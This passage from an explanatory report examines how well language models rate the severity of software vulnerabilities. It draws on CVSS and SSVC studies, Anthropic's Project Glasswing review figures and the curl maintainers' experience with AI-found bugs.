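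Splunk's system automatically posts its verdict to the internal ticket when the evidence meets its rules. People can change the verdict, and they still handle payments and messages to reporters. Nitu says mismatches between the system and human reviewers disappeared by the end of two months of testing, but gives no accuracy figure. Nitu also warns that "99% confidence" means nothing without a defined set of cases with known answers.

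Elastic argues that its system's mistakes affect efficiency and not safety, because a person reviews every report before the company acts. That is true only if the person checks carefully enough to notice when the system has wrongly rejected a report. The system saves time by letting an engineer decide in minutes instead of most of an hour, so an engineer who repeated the whole analysis would save no time. The rate at which engineers overrule the system would help show whether they are checking its work, but neither Elastic nor Splunk has published that figure.

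## Do models rate severity as human experts do?

Severity ratings help teams decide how soon to act on the reports they accept. In a test of eight language models on 240 bug bounty reports, no model gave the agreed severity level more than half the time, and most of the errors overstated the severity. But those models are now old, and human experts also disagree about severity far more than scores with a decimal place suggest.

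### How does a CVSS vector become a score?

A reviewer using CVSS does not choose the score directly. The reviewer answers eight questions about the flaw, called *metrics*, and a fixed formula turns the answers into the score. The list of answers is the *vector*. FIRST, the non-profit organisation that maintains CVSS, defines the metrics and gives a weight to each answer. These are the weights in version 3.1:

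| Metric | What it records | Answers and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether someone else has to do something | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
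| Scope (S) | Whether the harm crosses a security boundary | Unchanged or Changed (selects the formula) |
| Confidentiality (C), Integrity (I), Availability (A) | How much secrecy, correctness or service is lost | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

Scope is the hardest of these to understand. It depends on the *security authority*, the mechanism that decides who may access what, such as an operating system or an application. Scope is Changed if a flaw in a component under one authority lets an attacker affect a component under another. For example, it is Changed when an attacker can break out of a virtual machine and reach the host computer.

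NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the formula. When Scope is Unchanged, it is:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

If the impact is zero, so is the score, however easy the attack.

In the invented photo album flaw, any logged-in user can view anyone's private pictures over the internet but can't change or delete them. A reasonable vector is AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835, and Impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595. Their sum, 6.430, rounds up to 6.5, which is Medium severity.

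Another reviewer might argue that accounts are free, so the attacker needs no privileges. That change raises Exploitability to 3.887 and the score to 7.5, which is High. The mistake is easy to make, but FIRST's definitions favour the original answer because the attacker needs an ordinary user's access. Marking Scope as Changed instead would raise the score to 7.7, also High, because it selects a steeper impact formula, raises the weight for Low privileges and multiplies the total by 1.08.

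The maintainers of CVSS assigned severity levels to a sample of real vulnerabilities, then chose the numbers in the formula to reproduce those levels rather than deriving them from a deeper theory. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) checked the formula against the judgement of 12 of the maintainers. These experts compared 66 of the 2,592 possible vectors, and those 66 cover 90% of the vulnerabilities in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). On average, the formula's scores were 0.13 points from the nearest set of scores that fitted the experts' combined opinion. The formula is therefore a fair summary of its maintainers' judgement, provided that people can agree on the vector.

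### How often do experts agree with one another?

Models often rate severity differently from human experts. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 people who had been rating vulnerabilities with CVSS for an average of 6.5 years. Each person scored four short descriptions from a set of eight. The survey focused on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope, three metrics that experienced users had said cause arguments.

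For a flaw in the Chrome browser, about 70% of participants chose Network as the attack vector and 30% chose Local. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker plants code on a web page, and the code runs for everyone who visits. The official examples count the visit as user interaction, but only 58% of participants did. On Scope, about 60% chose Unchanged and 40% chose Changed for each of the five flaws examined, regardless of the correct answer. With that split, two participants picked at random would agree about 52% of the time.

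Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the same descriptions, mixed in with two new ones. Of the 59, 68% gave at least one repeated description a different severity level than before.

| Description scored again | Same level | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cross-site scripting | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server that reveals its software version | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Flaw in Adobe Acrobat | 15 | 6 | 6 |
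| Missing browser protection | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 67 | 24 | 27 |

Overall, people gave a different severity level than they had before in 43% of cases, and the new level was higher about as often as lower. Wunder and colleagues picked descriptions that were hard to rate consistently, so the figure for an ordinary queue is probably lower. In addition, 55% of participants said that colleagues always or often review their scores at work, a safeguard the survey lacked.

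Years of experience with CVSS had no measurable effect on how often people chose the correct answers. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them.

The experts also rarely gave a rating of None, even where the CVSS rules called for it. Under those rules, a flaw with no impact should score zero, which is a rating of None. The server that reveals its version and the missing browser protection do no damage by themselves, but only 9.2% of participants rated the server None and 7.1% rated the missing protection None.

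The closest figure to an accuracy rate for human raters comes from an older version of CVSS. According to Wunder and colleagues, Holm and Afridi found in 2015 that 38% of ratings by 384 participants differed in severity from the NVD's. A model that always matched a single human label would therefore agree with it more often than experts do.

### How far off were the models?

In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) tested eight models on 240 reports from Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI and machine-learning software. The vendor and the reporter agree on a CVSS vector during triage, and Huntr publishes it with the report. By these vectors, 43 of the reports were Critical, 77 High, 94 Medium, 25 Low and one None. The models read each full report, including the reporter's account of the damage an attacker could do.

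The researchers tried four kinds of prompt: a plain request for a score, and the same request with reasoning steps, a worked example or both. The best result was the correct level for 119 of the 240 reports (49.58%), which GPT-4o achieved with reasoning steps and the largest Llama 3.1 model achieved with reasoning steps and an example. Always answering Medium would have scored 39.17%, and a simple statistical program that counts words and phrases scored 42.92%. With only 240 reports, each figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

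If GPT-4o had used the five levels in the same proportions as the labels, its accuracy would correspond to a kappa of about 0.28. The models' ratings contained some information about severity. The best combination of model and prompt was off by two or more levels on 5% of reports, compared with 18% for always answering Medium and 42% for the worst combination.

Most of the errors were overestimates. Every model overrated the severity of at least 45% of the reports under every prompt, and one combination of model and prompt overrated 91%. But at least one combination also underrated 47.9% of the reports, so its errors were close to balanced.

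The models' errors were clearest at the bottom of the scale. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 Low reports, and none recognised the single None. The models rated between 75 and 123 reports High, against a true count of 77. They varied much more in how many reports they rated Critical. The small Qwen2.5-7B rated only two Critical and GPT-3.5-turbo rated 46, against a true count of 43. Some models therefore moved reports towards High from both ends of the scale.

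The minor flaws ended up in the same group as the serious ones, so a team can't correct the ratings by subtracting a level from each, as it could if every rating were one level too high.

Feng and colleagues offer a good explanation for the missing Low ratings. A reviewer can justify a high score by finding one plausible way to do serious damage, but a low score requires confidence that no such way exists, and a report seldom contains evidence of that. The models also did worst on types of flaw whose severity depends on the surrounding system. Across all models and prompts, median accuracy was 62.5% for faulty access control but only 28.6% for file uploads, where the danger depends on what the server does with the uploaded file.

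Training the four smallest models further on other bounty reports helped a little, and one reached 56.25%. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the training settings using results on the same 240 reports.

### What did the models misread?

Feng and colleagues studied four reports closely to find out why the scores were too high. They compared the models' reasons for each metric with the label, asked follow-up questions, and describe three kinds of mistake.

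Models can rate a flaw by its potential harm rather than its actual harm. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files on a server. The reporter added that an attacker could, for instance, install login keys or a program for controlling the machine. The label gave Confidentiality as None because the flaw itself disclosed no data. Every model that produced a usable answer chose High. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning went from overwriting files to running code, then to reading data.

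FIRST tells analysts to limit the impact to an outcome that they "are confident an attacker is able to achieve". This guidance discourages long chains of speculation, but it doesn't define where speculation begins. Someone who can overwrite any file on a server can often take it over, so an expert might defend the models' answer. Feng and colleagues accept that CVSS doesn't define where analysts should stop following the consequences.

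**The models treated a large impact as a change of scope.** The CVSS 3.0 specification gives the example of a flaw in Microsoft Word that lets an attacker compromise all the system files on a computer. Scope is Unchanged because Word and the files are under the same authority. All the models in the study answered Changed. GPT-4o's stated reason was that the damage had crossed from the application into the operating system.

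This is a clearer error, because the specification states the answer. The error concerns Scope, the metric people find hardest, although people tend to make the opposite mistake. Most participants in Wunder and colleagues' study chose Unchanged even for cross-site scripting, where the official answer is Changed. FIRST dropped Scope from CVSS version 4.0, so this problem should fade as organisations adopt that version.

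The models often noted that a report was incomplete and then raised the severity, assuming the worst about the missing information. Feng and colleagues say that an assessor should treat a missing fact as unknown and score only what the report supports.

The CVSS standard does allow some worst-case assumptions. FIRST's specification says that a base score assumes the "reasonable worst case" across the places where people might use the software. The CVSS user guide gives the same instruction for flaws in code libraries, which other programs call in many different ways. A model that scores a library flaw as reachable over a network may therefore be following the guidance, but treating every unstated protection as absent goes much further than the guidance does.

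The evidence for the three mistakes is weaker than for the upward errors. The researchers identified them from four reports and one textbook example, and have not counted how often each occurs in the other 236 reports. They also relied partly on the models' explanations, which may not show what caused the score.

### Would newer models do better?

All eight models date from January 2025 or earlier. Feng and colleagues did not test the latest models because of the cost, but they doubt that greater capability alone would solve the problem. They point out that DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, did no better than GPT-4o. This is weak evidence, because the two models are less than a year apart and the difference in their results is within the margin of error.

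There is a little evidence on later models. According to Feng and colleagues, *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah et al., 2025) reported that GPT-5 rated about 79% of individual metrics correctly across more than 31,000 short vulnerability descriptions. That is well above 50%, but it is the accuracy per metric, and a vector has eight metrics. If errors were independent, only about 15% of vectors would be completely correct. The true share is probably higher, because errors tend to fall on the same difficult descriptions.

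Feng and colleagues also ran a case study with two newer models on four Huntr reports. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 a Python interpreter and the CVSS specification, and gave the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 no tools. Each model scored the original reports and rewritten versions that separated what an attacker gains, what the reporter's test showed, what the reporter claimed and what remained unknown.

One report described a website that let users change their email address without entering their password. Opus 5.5 reasoned that an attacker could change the address, request a password reset and take over the account, which the reporter had not claimed. The model scored the original report 6.1 and the rewritten version 4.2, lowering its ratings for Confidentiality and Integrity from High to Low. An earlier rewrite, which explicitly said that the reporter had not claimed a takeover, scored 2.4.

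It is hard to say which of these scores was best, because Huntr's published label for the report is 8.1 (High) and the NVD's is 3.5 (Low). The model's original 6.1 falls between them. The two sources also disagreed on two of the remaining three reports, though by less than a point. If the model's supposed mistake had been larger, its score would have been closer to the kind of label that Feng and colleagues used for all 240 reports.

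The rewritten format had drawbacks. Opus 5.5 scored a code injection report 9.8 in its original form, the same as the NVD, but 7.8 when rewritten, which was further from both published labels. On the file-overwriting report, Haiku 5.5 scored only what the reporter's test had shown, the creation of a file, and gave the flaw 4.0. Feng and colleagues consider this an error in the opposite direction because it ignores what the attacker could do next.

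The newer models improved in some respects. Opus 5.5 calculated every score correctly. A current frontier model also answered the Microsoft Word question correctly, although it may have remembered the example from the specification. When the prompt allowed it, both Claude models marked the attack vector and the required privileges as undetermined on all three reports about code libraries. This is more useful to a triage team than a guess, because someone who knows the software can supply the missing facts.

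Four reports are too few to establish an error rate, but the direction of the errors is consistent with what happened at curl, where maintainers lowered most of OSS Scanner's severity ratings. People in Anthropic's disclosure programme have checked a newer model's severity ratings on a much larger scale.

### Do a model's scores follow from its own vector?

A fixed formula determines the score from the vector, but a model can still report a different score from the one its own vector gives. In Feng and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-R1 and the largest Llama model both produced a vector that scores 10.0 but reported 9.8. DeepSeek-R1 relied on a value that it attributed to the official calculator, and Llama made up a numerical weight for Scope, which has none. The error mattered little here because both scores are rated Critical.

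The mismatch can be much worse in a small model such as Phi-3.5-mini, which Microsoft released in 2024 and which can run on a laptop. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, Dixit, Dong and Li (2026) asked it for a vector, a score and a severity level for each of 2,000 published vulnerabilities. Its score matched its vector in 3.4% of cases, and its level matched its score in 37%. It rated 62.4% of the vulnerabilities Critical, compared with 13.3% in the NVD.

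Dixit and colleagues had the model choose only the vector and used ordinary software to calculate the score. This raised the share of correct levels from 20.8% to 43.5%, still below the 47.5% that a reviewer would get by always answering Medium. The average error in the score grew from 1.58 points to 2.08 because the vectors were poor too. Calculating the score in software removes the arithmetic errors and makes it possible to trace a bad rating to a particular metric, but it doesn't correct the metrics that the model gets wrong.

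People aren't always consistent in this sense either. One participant in Wunder and colleagues' survey thought a harmless issue deserved a Low score and admitted choosing Physical as the attack vector to get one. Metric values chosen to produce a particular score will always match it, so a match doesn't show that the reviewer assessed the flaw properly.

Dixit and colleagues then trained Phi-3.5-mini on about 40,000 vulnerabilities from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on 36,325 from 2024. The trained model's score matched its own vector 99.8% of the time. It gave the correct severity level for 69.9% of the vulnerabilities and the exact vector for 48.8%. In another 25.5%, only one metric was wrong.

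A single metric can change a severity score enough to mislead a team. The NVD rated one flaw 8.8, or High, because an attack required some action by a user. The description didn't mention a user, so the trained model set User Interaction to None, which raised the score to 9.8, or Critical. In another case, the NVD apparently took the phrase "administrative service" to mean that the attacker needed administrator rights, and scored the flaw 7.2. The model evidently relied on the words "malicious user" and again gave 9.8. A human reader with only the description could have made the same choices.

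The trained model still erred upwards, by 0.33 points on average. It gave 20% of the vulnerabilities a score of 9.8, compared with 10.5% in the NVD, and recognised only 11.4% of the Low ones. A much simpler statistical classifier that also predicted each metric and then applied the formula had the same average error. Feng and colleagues had concluded that the upward error was specific to language models, because their own simple classifier mostly answered Medium. The later result suggests that some of the error comes from the task. A program that fills gaps in a description with the most common answer for each metric will often produce the vector for 9.8, the most common Critical score, even when an unmentioned condition makes the flaw less serious.

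Short vulnerability descriptions are easier for models to score than full reports, at least by average error. *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites an earlier study in which GPT-4o, given 24 examples, was off by an average of 0.61 points on descriptions. The best combination in Feng and colleagues' test was off by 1.58 on full reports. In the earlier study, classifiers built for the task did better than GPT-4o when they had enough labelled data. But a description is often the result of triage, in which someone has already established the facts and left out the reporter's speculation. Good results on descriptions are therefore weak evidence of how a model would rate an incoming report.

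Demand for automatic scores has grown since April 15, 2026, when NIST, which runs the NVD, stopped adding scores and other details to most new entries. It now prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to exploit and flaws in software that the US government uses or considers critical. As a result, researchers will have fewer fresh human labels for testing new models.

### Does a decision tree work better than a score?

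Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and Carnegie Mellon University, replaces severity scores, which don't specify how a team should respond, with a decision tree. The team answers four questions: whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control they would gain, and how badly an attack would affect the organisation's work or people's safety. The answers lead to one of four actions: Track, Track* (watch more closely), Attend or Act. For example, a flaw that attackers are already using to take over machines would usually lead to Act at a power plant.

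*Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 on 384 vulnerabilities. It used 12 kinds of prompt and descriptions of three organisations: a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure centre. With three attempts at each combination, this came to 165,888 queries. The models answered the four questions and ordinary software applied the tree to their answers, so the models could not make a mistake in the final step.

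Agreement on the resulting action was still very poor, with kappa ranging from 0.06 to 0.10 in the power plant setting. DeepSeek-R1 did better on weighted kappa but reached only the range conventionally called "fair".

All four models recommended actions that were too urgent more often than actions that were not urgent enough. Gemini was the most accurate. Of its 41,472 recommendations across the three organisations, about 22,200 (54%) were correct and about 11,900 (29%) were too urgent. The other three models' recommendations were too urgent more often than they were correct. These errors defeat much of the purpose of SSVC, which is meant to leave most vulnerabilities at Track so that people can concentrate on the few that need immediate work.

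The models were best at judging whether attackers were already exploiting a flaw. Gemini's best F1 score on that question was 0.79. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and 1 is a perfect score.) No model scored above 0.43 when judging the effect on the organisation. That question was partly artificial, because CISA's data contains no answers to it. The researchers set the correct answers themselves, high for the power plant and low for the leisure centre, and gave the models only a general description to work from. An organisation that knows which of its systems matter could answer the question without a model.

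The researchers tested only models that were inexpensive even at the time. Familiarity with the test vulnerabilities doesn't seem to have inflated the results. Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, in *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization* (2026), split the same 384 vulnerabilities by date and found that three of the models tended to do better on those published after their training data ended. They suspect that the models had learned outdated assessments of the older vulnerabilities, since experts revise their assessments as they learn more. The newer vulnerabilities may also have been easier to classify.

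In some risk assessments, models have given lower ratings than experts did, but they tend to rate software flaws higher than experts do under both CVSS and SSVC. A team that ordered its queue by these ratings would rarely leave a serious flaw at the very bottom, but it would have to read many minor reports before reaching some of the serious ones.

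## What happened when people checked thousands of findings that a model had rated?

On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reports that by November 2 outside security firms had checked 6,376 possible flaws that its Claude models found in open-source software, and had confirmed 94.2% as real. In one set of reviews, experts gave the same severity rating as Claude 89% of the time, but in a later and larger set, they lowered nearly a third of the High and Critical ratings on real flaws. Maintainers seem to have lowered even more.

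### How does the programme work?

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic also ran the model on open-source projects itself. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model first rates each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies of the model then examine one file each, starting with the most promising. Each copy works on a machine with no internet access. It reads the code, runs the program to test for suspected flaws and reports any it finds.

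Another copy of Mythos Preview then receives the report and a request to confirm that the flaw is "real and interesting". This step is meant to remove bugs that are genuine but would affect almost nobody. However, the second copy may overlook the same things as the first.

People then review the most serious findings, usually at one of six outside security firms. The firm reproduces the flaw, rates its severity independently, checks whether a fix already exists and writes the report for the maintainers. The maintainers may give a third rating when they publish an advisory. If they disagree with Anthropic about severity, Anthropic generally accepts their view.

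Some maintainers ask for unreviewed findings, and by November 2 Anthropic had sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without going through the firms. That is 63% of the 5,087 findings it had reported in total.

### How often did the reviewers agree with Claude?

Anthropic has published severity figures three times, each for a different group of findings. The table also includes the overall counts of valid findings. The May count for all severities comes from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026).

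| Group | Reviewed | Valid | Agreement on severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7, reports checked by contractors | 198 | not given | 89% exact, 98% within one level |
| May 22, all severities | 1,900 | 1,726 (90.8%) | not given |
| May 22, rated High or Critical by Claude | 1,752 | 1,587 (90.6%) | 1,094 (62.4%) confirmed as High or Critical |
| November 2, all severities | 6,376 | 6,009 (94.2%) | not given |
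| November 2, ledger findings reviewed by firms | 1,868 | not given | 88.0% exact, 97.9% within one level |

The May figures for High and Critical findings come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the project's first weeks. Reviewers confirmed only 62.4% of the 1,752 findings as High or Critical because the model made two kinds of error. They found that 165 findings were not valid, and that another 493 were valid but did not confirm those as High or Critical. If the reviewers rated every valid finding, as Anthropic's account of the process implies, they lowered 31% of the valid ones to Medium or Low.

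April's figure counts only exact matches, so a flaw that Claude rated Critical and a contractor rated High was a miss. The May figure would count such a flaw as confirmed. Exact agreement on the valid findings in May was therefore at most 69%, about 20 points below April's figure. With 198 reports in the April group, that gap is too large to be due to chance.

### Why was agreement lower in May?

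Differences in which findings were reviewed could explain much of the gap. In April, a small research team was sending its most severe bugs to contractors. The team focused on memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, partly because a crash detector can confirm them. By May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects. If the first reports were the clearest, agreement would fall as reviewers moved on to more ordinary findings.

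The reviewers may also have changed. Carlini and colleagues refer to professional contractors, while the May update describes six firms and says Anthropic reviewed a small number of findings. One strict firm could have lowered many ratings, but the dashboard doesn't report results by firm.

Another possibility is that reviewers saw Claude's rating and tended to accept it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that Claude's rating is recorded before any outside review, so Claude couldn't have changed its rating to match the firm's, but the firm could still have known Claude's. An 88% or 89% match is high for severity ratings. The experts surveyed by Wunder and colleagues often disagreed even with their own earlier ratings, although they had only short descriptions, while the firms had reproduced the flaws. Anthropic could measure the effect of seeing Claude's rating by hiding it from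 a random half of the reviewers. This effect would explain the drop in May only if reviewers relied less on Claude's ratings by then, and there is no evidence that they did.

The November figures make selection look more likely. They come from Anthropic's *ledger*, a public list of findings that it has reported or plans to report to maintainers:

| Claude's rating | Firm: Critical | Firm: High | Firm: Medium | Firm: Low | Same rating |
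|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (302) | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 56% |
| High (1,128) | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 96% |
| Medium (404) | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 91% |
| Low (34) | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 79% |

Kappa for this table is about 0.78, far higher than the older models achieved on bug bounty reports. Claude gave the higher rating in 169 of the 225 disagreements, mostly on findings it had rated Critical. The firms lowered 44% of all Claude's Critical ratings, mainly to High, but kept nearly all of its High ratings.

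In the November table, firms lowered only 57 (4%) of Claude's 1,430 High and Critical ratings to Medium or Low. But reviewers had already lowered 493 such ratings by May. Unless many of those ratings changed later, at least 436 of them are missing from the table, even though it covers findings discovered since November 2025. The table contains fewer than a third as many findings as the firms had confirmed.

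Anthropic gives priority to High and Critical flaws when it reports to maintainers, so a finding that a firm had lowered to Medium would probably enter the ledger later. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ledger contains about 400 findings that the firms rated Medium. Anthropic has also withdrawn some entries and removed duplicates. The 88% covers only the findings that reached the ledger, so the May figure is a better guide to how many of Claude's High and Critical ratings reviewers uphold.

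### What does "valid" include?

A finding counts as valid in these figures if a security firm, or in a few cases Anthropic, confirmed it as real. Valid findings can include flaws that someone had already reported, and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix because they are outside the project's threat model or in code that an attacker can't normally reach. Anthropic says it counts these because it depends on the firms to confirm bugs, and learns what the maintainers think only after they have read the report. It adds that a firm can wrongly confirm or wrongly reject a finding. It considers the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure of impact. By November 2, maintainers had patched 629 of the reported findings.

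The definition makes a large difference. In the OSS Scanner batch, curl's maintainers agreed that 91% of the findings described a real fault, close to the share that Anthropic's firms confirmed in May, but accepted only 11% as vulnerabilities. Reading 94.2% as the share of findings that maintainers would accept as vulnerabilities would greatly overestimate that share.

### Are the unreviewed findings as good?

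The firms had reviewed 17% of the 37,966 candidates by November. A *candidate* is any crash or suspected flaw that Claude has produced, before anyone has checked it. The reviewed sample was skewed toward candidates that Claude had rated as severe. In May, candidates rated High or Critical made up 27% of the total but about 92% of those reviewed.

Echo, a software security company that compiled the May figures, warns that the 90.8% may describe only the best candidates, according to Help Net Security. The concern is reasonable, but the limited evidence doesn't point to a steep drop in quality among the rest. The May counts imply that reviewers had also checked roughly 150 findings that Claude rated Medium or Low, and about 94% were valid. From May to November, the firms checked 4,476 more findings and confirmed about 96%. But Anthropic may have chosen these for their quality too, and some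 came from other Claude models.

Anthropic has nevertheless extended the reviewed results to findings that had not been reviewed. In April, Carlini and colleagues used the 89% agreement to suggest that Mythos Preview had found over a thousand more Critical flaws and thousands more High ones, provided that the remaining findings resembled the reviewed ones. In May, Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings that the model had rated High or Critical, and estimated that nearly 3,900 would be confirmed. The May results on severity were much less favourable than those from April.

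Checking a random sample of 300 unreviewed candidates would help to settle the matter, and the firms have checked nearly fifteen times that many since May. If about 90% of the unreviewed candidates were valid, the sample would give an estimate accurate to within three or four percentage points.

### How did maintainers rate the same flaws?

Maintainers gave findings much lower severity ratings than Claude did. In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, compared their ratings for all ledger findings that both had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them High or Critical, and the maintainers 51.3% (Garrity 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). In the November comparison with the firms, however, Claude rated 77% High or Critical and the firms 76%.

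The two comparisons cover different findings. A maintainer's rating usually comes from a published advisory, so Garrity's set leaves out most flaws that are still private or unfixed. Still, a gap of 40 points is hard to put down to selection alone, and Help Net Security describes the same pattern in a smaller group. Of the flaws published by May, 27 had an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The table compares Mythos Preview's ratings with those from maintainers and independent CVSS scoring:

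| Severity | Mythos Preview | Maintainers and independent scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The ratings differed for 14 of the 27 flaws. The model rated 13 of these too high and one, a flaw in the data-processing tool jq, too low. Only one of its eight Critical ratings was upheld.

One of the others concerned Temporal, software that runs long chains of automated tasks for many separate groups of users. Mythos Preview described an attacker who could control other groups' tasks. Temporal's maintainers scored the flaw 2.3, or Low, because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential and could affect only tasks they knew about. For a flaw in the storage program MinIO, the model's rating was Critical, an outside firm's was High and the maintainers settled on Medium. The attacker would need an administrator-level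 credential for the whole system and could only read data.

In both cases, the rating depended on what access an attacker would already have. The MinIO case also shows that a security firm can miss some of what the maintainers know. Anthropic similarly says that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude does not have when it rates a finding. It says the firms' ratings tend to be lower than Claude's because the firms take some of that context into account.

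Garrity suspects that the model was given a generic request for a severity rating, and that a specialist's prompt might have worked better. The public data isn't enough to confirm this. Garrity's main complaint about severity in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) is that the ledger gives only the final levels. Without a CVSS vector, outsiders can't tell whether Claude misjudged the attacker's access, the damage or something else, or whether Claude, the firms and the maintainers were using the same scale. curl's team, for example, doesn't use CVSS.

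Maintainers' ratings are imperfect too. Maintainers know their software best, but some may lean towards lower ratings because a High rating can mean urgent work and unwelcome attention. Their ratings are still usually the more useful ones for a team deciding what to fix first.

### What happened to curl's five findings?

The curl maintainers checked Mythos's five "confirmed" vulnerabilities themselves, with no security firm in between. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the scan covered 178,000 lines of code, and that the team accepted only one of the five and dismissed three as documented behaviour.

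Bad luck is unlikely to explain this result, even with only five findings. If each finding had an independent 90.6% chance of acceptance, maintainers would accept at most one of the five about once in 2,800 times. The definition of "valid" probably matters more. A firm could have confirmed that the code behaved as the model described and counted some of the documented limitations as real bugs that the maintainers won't fix.

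curl is also an unusually hard place to find new flaws. Other AI tools had prompted between 200 and 300 fixes there in the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability*, some people in the industry thought the result said more about curl's strong security than about the model's limits. This is plausible, because a low base rate of real vulnerabilities lowers any scanner's precision.

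Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, since its results were not much better than those of earlier AI tools. But he praised the rest of the report, which explained about twenty ordinary bugs well and contained hardly any false positives. He thinks AI tools are much better at finding security flaws than older code analysers.

### How far can outsiders check the figures?

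Anthropic built the model, chose which findings to send for review, engaged the firms and published the results. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected to this arrangement in June. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he found "something fishy about the data" and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem.

Anthropic withholds details because most of the flaws are still unfixed and attackers could use them. It does publish a *hash* of each ledger entry, a digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the entry. The hash covers Claude's severity rating and the firm's, if there was one at the time. Once a finding becomes public, anyone can check whether Anthropic has changed those ratings since. Readers can't learn from the hashes how Anthropic chose the findings or what the reviewers had seen.

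Garrity found other discrepancies in September. The dashboard counted 421 findings as patched, while the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. By November, the ledger's count had reached only 217. That month, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck asked how the rate of valid findings could rise to 94.2% while Anthropic was marking more than 1,600 ledger entries as duplicates and had withdrawn 419.

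The rise in duplicates is less damaging than VulnCheck suggests. Anthropic uses this label when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug, while VulnCheck treats the rise as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Both of Anthropic's findings can be real, so the label doesn't lower the rate of valid findings, but it does mean that the number of candidates overstates the number of separate flaws. After finding the duplicates, Anthropic lowered its totals for findings reported to maintainers and acknowledged by them. Withdrawals are harder to interpret, because Anthropic may withdraw an entry for being wrong, for repeating a known issue or only because someone edited its details.

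Anthropic and its critics agree that too few people are available to check the findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gives this shortage as the background to OSS Scanner, which opened in October. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), projects that join receive the models' reports without human review. They learn about flaws sooner, but their maintainers have to do the checking that the firms would have done. The 45 reports kept curl's team busy for days, and eleven of the bugs were still unfixed on November 18. Stenberg found the reports far too long and the flaws mostly trivial, and said that curl might reconsider taking part if this continued.

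## How well do models review safety cases and risk assessments?

A maintainer can often settle a bug report by following its steps, but people who review safety cases and risk assessments seldom have such a direct test. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use. The broader term *assurance case* also covers arguments about security or reliability. The argument starts from one broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until each rests on evidence such as a test result. For a hospital pump that gives patients painkillers, one narrower claim might be that the pump will not deliver too much. A month of trouble-free use would support that claim, but the argument must also cover faults that didn't occur that month.

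A *risk assessment* rates how likely something is to go wrong and how much harm would follow. Even later events may not show whether a rating was right, because chance affects whether a supplier suffers a break-in, however well it is run.

A safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). The developer reviews the case first, and then a certification authority looks for weak evidence or major flaws in the reasoning. Outside reviewers usually know the system less well than its developers. Some spend so much effort finding the argument in the documents that they mainly check how it is presented.

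### Do models rate a company's risk as professionals do?

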